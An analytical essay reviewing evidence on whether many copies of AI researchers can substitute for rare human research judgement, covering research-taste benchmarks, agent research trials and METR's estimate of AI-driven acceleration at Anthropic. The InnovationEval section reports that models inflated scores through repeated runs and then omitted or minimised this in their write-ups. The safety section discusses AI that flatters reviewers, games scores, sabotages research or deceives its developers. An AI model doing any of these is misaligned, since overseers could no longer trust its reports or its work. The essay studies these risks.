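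The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and the two agreed 77 percent of the time. Agreement was 68 percent without the two-point rule, and a real knockout tournament would include many of these closer pairs. At 68 percent, the best of 1,024 proposals would win all ten rounds only 2 percent of the time.

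Most AI models did no better than guessing. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was right 48 percent of the time with little reasoning and 60 percent with the maximum. Its accuracy also rose, from 46 to 58 percent, when it had to score each proposal without seeing the other. No other model improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test. Fable 5's improvement is some evidence that speed can improve judgement, because a fast copy has time to reason longer about each choice. But guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 60 percent is only just distinguishable from luck. The pairs also overlap, since one proposal can appear in up to ten of them.

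Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Thousands of copies would share such biases, so a vote among them would not correct the errors, but a laboratory that knew about a bias could often design its evaluations to avoid it.

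In 17 percent of the disagreements in the researchers' recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know about earlier work. Careful copies that had read the whole literature should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But more reading would not settle all of the disagreements that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations (23 percent), or from different views of what makes research valuable (21 percent).

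The 77 percent figure measures agreement between researchers, and their accuracy could be higher. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability *a*. Two researchers then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which equals 77 percent when *a* is about 87 percent. By the same reasoning, Fable 5 would be right about 64 percent of the time. The best proposal would then survive the knockout 24 percent of the time with an expert judge and 1 percent with Fable 5. If researchers tend to make the same mistakes, however, they are less accurate than this calculation implies.

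Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test cannot show whether the researchers preferred the right ones. This matters most for unusual ideas. All ten researchers might have given low scores to a proposal that would have changed the field, and a model that recognized its value would have lost marks. The benchmark also leaves out pairs that nobody judged with strong confidence, which may often include unusual ideas. Training copies to do well on this kind of test could teach them to judge like a typical good researcher, a level the laboratory's copies have already reached.

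### Citations as a measure of taste

Another test of judgement is picking out which published papers became influential. *TastyBench* (2025) measured influence by "citation velocity", the rate at which a paper collects citations. It took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models with reinforcement learning and ranked them by citations over their first 15 months. It then gave AI models short descriptions of the papers' methods, without the results, and asked which of two projects a researcher should pursue.

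Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. They did no better when told outright that the aim was to collect citations quickly, or when given longer descriptions. These models are now about a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Judging ideas by citations avoids relying on a few experts' opinions about untested proposals, but citations measure popularity as well as quality. A famous author or a large computing budget can attract them. All 38 papers had been published and cited at least 20 times, so the test could not show whether a model recognizes an idea that will fail. The developers did not give the test to people, so they could not say whether the models were worse than human researchers.

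Chan and colleagues give more encouraging examples, in which AI predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would succeed. A prediction about an experiment can be checked against the result, and developers can train a model on thousands of past results. But they have much less data for training a model to judge which questions are worth asking.

### A test with a known human solution

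Epoch AI's InnovationEval doesn't need an expert's opinion because it uses a discovery whose value researchers have already measured. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which AI agents were asked to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to improve on a strong existing method.

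Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by adapting earlier methods it had access to. Its share was 35 percent by a more generous measure, but its method also made training much slower. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, no real improvement, according to Owen's full report (2026).

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and they identified this as misleading in their reasoning. Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only briefly.

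Adding copies would make it easier to mistake a lucky result for a good method. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. If 10,000 copies each try it once, the highest score will be about 3.9 points above the method's true average, on average, and a laboratory that takes the best reported result will often pick a lucky run. The laboratory can guard against this by having other copies repeat the leading experiments with fresh runs, which takes computing power but does not require a brilliant judge.

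Newer models did better, though probably because they had prior exposure to SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 also started to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, and the model still did not match the published result.

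Fable 5.1 had the right idea, SDPO, but dropped it. A thousand copies might have thought of SDPO many times and abandoned it each time for the same reason. The failure with the paper in hand also shows that having the right idea isn't enough. Researchers have to make a promising method work, which requires telling a bad idea from a good one with a bug in its code.

These percentages come from a single discovery and could be quite different for another. Each model also worked with a limited budget, and Epoch AI did not test whether hundreds of agents would have found something better.

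### Two papers that their authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work.

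One question was how language models take on different personalities and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model differs from the data it was built to handle. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken software and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the authors. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, rejected them within hours and settled for weaker ones. On the second question, the agent dropped six approaches in the first 14 hours and never seriously changed direction in the remaining 110. It then argued that no good detector of the kind it sought could exist, which one author called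 a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

AI reviewers noticed many of the problems. The agents' own reviewer, a separate copy that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. It made many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think this might mean AI can judge research better than it can produce it. They cannot be sure, because both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

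One outside reviewing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents relied on it too heavily. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this reviewer is not trustworthy on its own, and that computing power is not what limits automated research.

More copies could correct some of these failures. A laboratory could assign one group of copies to each of the six early approaches and require each group to run a large enough experiment before giving up. If one approach worked, its results would make the choice fairly easy. But this rule would force some copies to persist with hopeless ideas, and a laboratory with limited chips would soon need someone to decide which approaches deserved the larger experiments. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time alone would have helped. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 and finished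 before the deadline.

The study has obvious weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. Several members of the core team had publicly argued that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced how they set up and interpreted the experiment. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably does not explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest models, because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research.

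Later tests also show a gap between doing research tasks and directing research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models all fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges. Agents had 12 hours and had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

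### Progress at Anthropic

AI has sped up AI research despite these failures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of this acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, is probably due to AI.

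METR's estimate is uncertain. Its central figure is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of what might slow progress down. Outsiders therefore cannot check how METR reached the 80 percent.

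Even a doubling of the pace of AI progress would mean that AI is adding a great deal of labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training, so software must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments contribute equally to software, its progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased by a factor of 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

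Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same result however many people it hired. Davidson and Houlden's exponents support her view, though less strongly. Their exponent for adding researchers to a fixed supply of chips is 0.3, so making software progress two to three times as fast would take 10 to 39 times as many people.

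METR's finding is compatible with the failed research tests because it tracks how quickly Anthropic's models improve, regardless of who had the ideas. An AI that could not invent SDPO could still double the pace by writing code, running experiments and testing ideas that people suggest. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) describes AI coding as speeding up all the humans who do AI research.

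It is hard to tell how much direction those people still provide. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says humans make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. But this percentage counts small and large decisions equally, and the few that people make may include which problem to work on and when to abandon an approach. People appear to have a larger role in Chan and colleagues' figures. In August, AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, and people were more closely involved in the rest.

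Anthropic also kept its best researchers while its progress accelerated. The acceleration is therefore good evidence that AI labour helps a company that already has excellent judgement, but the laboratory wants to know what happens without that judgement. Anthropic could find out by letting agents choose every experiment in some randomly selected projects, then comparing the results with those of similar projects that people direct and that have the same number of chips.

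Whether copies can replace rare genius here depends partly on what kind of work improves models. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at leading companies requires open-ended research and how much comes from steadily raising scores on known tests. If most progress comes from raising scores, copies of competent researchers could do nearly all the work, and a company would need its best researcher mainly when known methods stopped working.

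### Which parts of AI safety research give clear feedback

AI safety researchers hope to use automated researchers too, because people alone may be too slow to make increasingly capable AI safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how this could work in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it:

- **"Number go up" research** has a score to improve. In alignment, the score might be how often a model cheats on its tasks or flatters its users.
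- **Normal science** has experiments, but people have to interpret them. Carlsmith includes much of alignment research here, such as studying the inner workings of models or building models with deliberate flaws to see how the flaws arise.
- **Conceptual research** has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle a dispute, so people can only think and argue. It includes working out how an AI might become dangerous in ways nobody has yet observed, and deciding whether an overall plan for safety is sound.

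Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds. People have a good record of evaluating physics and biology, and companies have strong commercial reasons to develop AI that does such work well. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people have long disagreed. Alignment researchers disagree even about which of their field's existing work is good.

TASTE gives some reason to be less optimistic about the middle category. Its proposals were all for empirical safety research, yet the experts initially agreed only 53 percent of the time. However, they were judging plans, which are harder to judge than results. A laboratory might run many mediocre experiments and still recognize an important result. This would take computing power, and Carlsmith warns that some safety experiments could need a lot of it, for instance if researchers had to train large models from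 scratch in several different ways.

A difference in feedback could also leave AI safety research behind. Suppose copies speed up all capabilities research tenfold, but only half of safety research, because the other half waits for human judgement. Safety research would then take 55 percent of its former time, a speedup of about 1.8. These proportions are only illustrative, but adding copies would not help much, since safety research would go only twice as fast even if the copies did their half instantly. Keeping up would require better judgement of conceptual work or slower capabilities research.

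Carlsmith wants AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The laboratory's copies fall short of this by assumption. But he is cautiously optimistic that people could build such an AI without major conceptual advances, mainly by doing a lot of the kind of empirical research they already do. Good copies are well suited to that work. They could run many experiments on methods for supervising AI, and the results might help build a system with better judgement than their own.

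### Whether competent copies would recognize a new idea

Some safety problems may need an idea that no competent researcher would think of. Soares's claim that leading alignment researchers do not "stack" is about producing such ideas. Even if one of the 10,000 copies did produce one, the others would still have to recognize it.

Recognizing a good idea is often easier than having it. In October 2026, AI generated a proof that matrix multiplication can reach an exponent of 9/4, and mathematicians needed only weeks to re-prove and extend the result. Carlsmith similarly argues that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must also think people can recognize a solution. If the copies are as good as ordinary human researchers, they should be able to help recognize one too.

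He also says this may not carry over to AI. People usually know that a colleague is trying to do good research, which makes the colleague's work easier to trust. An AI may instead write what its reviewers like to read, or find a way to score well without solving the problem, as the agents in Epoch AI's test did. In the worst case, it may sabotage the research while pursuing its own aims. Reviewers would then need to judge an argument almost entirely on its merits, which is hardest in conceptual work.

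Copies could divide up the evaluation, with one group looking for errors in the reasoning, another searching for earlier work, and others debating the remaining points in front of a judge. Carlsmith groups such methods under "scalable oversight", the use of AI to extend people's ability to evaluate work. These methods should catch misreadings and missed references, two of the causes of disagreement in TASTE.

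He doubts that dividing the work is always enough. He suggests that a huge team of average online workers probably could not evaluate a new string theory paper, even if they split the job into small tasks and listened to AIs debate it. The laboratory's copies have a better chance because they are much closer in ability to the person whose idea they must judge. But if the idea depends on a way of seeing the problem that none of them has, they might check every step and still miss why it matters.

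A developer could also train a model to imitate a particular expert instead of asking the copies to judge. Hubinger and colleagues proposed something similar, asking a model to predict what alignment researchers would write. Carlsmith thinks imitation would be a quick route to automated alignment research if it stayed accurate on questions the expert had never considered, but he regards its accuracy on such questions as an open question. There may also be too little material to learn from, since the field is young and has few experts.

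The hopeful answer is that the copies do not have to recognize a good idea immediately. Some copies could derive predictions from it, test them and use the results to persuade the others. Carlsmith notes that researchers became able to test some purely theoretical ideas as models improved, such as the idea that an AI might behave well only to deceive its developers. He also finds current AI systems decent at philosophy, and conceptual research does not have to wait for experiments. With enough copies, a laboratory could explore the consequences of hundreds of strange ideas that human researchers would not have time to take seriously.

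Many fast copies may not be able to replace rare genius when an idea has to be right before anyone can test it. If a safety plan fails only when an AI becomes powerful enough to defeat it, the test that reveals the flaw may come too late. Copies that share a blind spot could all judge the plan sound, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. The best researcher might be worth more than all of the copies if that person could see the flaw and persuade the others. The laboratory would also have to know whom to believe, which is difficult when leading researchers disagree.

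Developers could test copies' ability to recognize new ideas on theoretical claims about AI that later experiments confirmed or refuted. They would train a model only on texts from before those experiments, mix the claims with others from the same period, and ask groups of copies which ones deserved attention. Unlike TASTE, this would compare the copies' judgement with the experimental results. It would still leave out ideas that nobody can test yet, and the copies might be worse at judging those.
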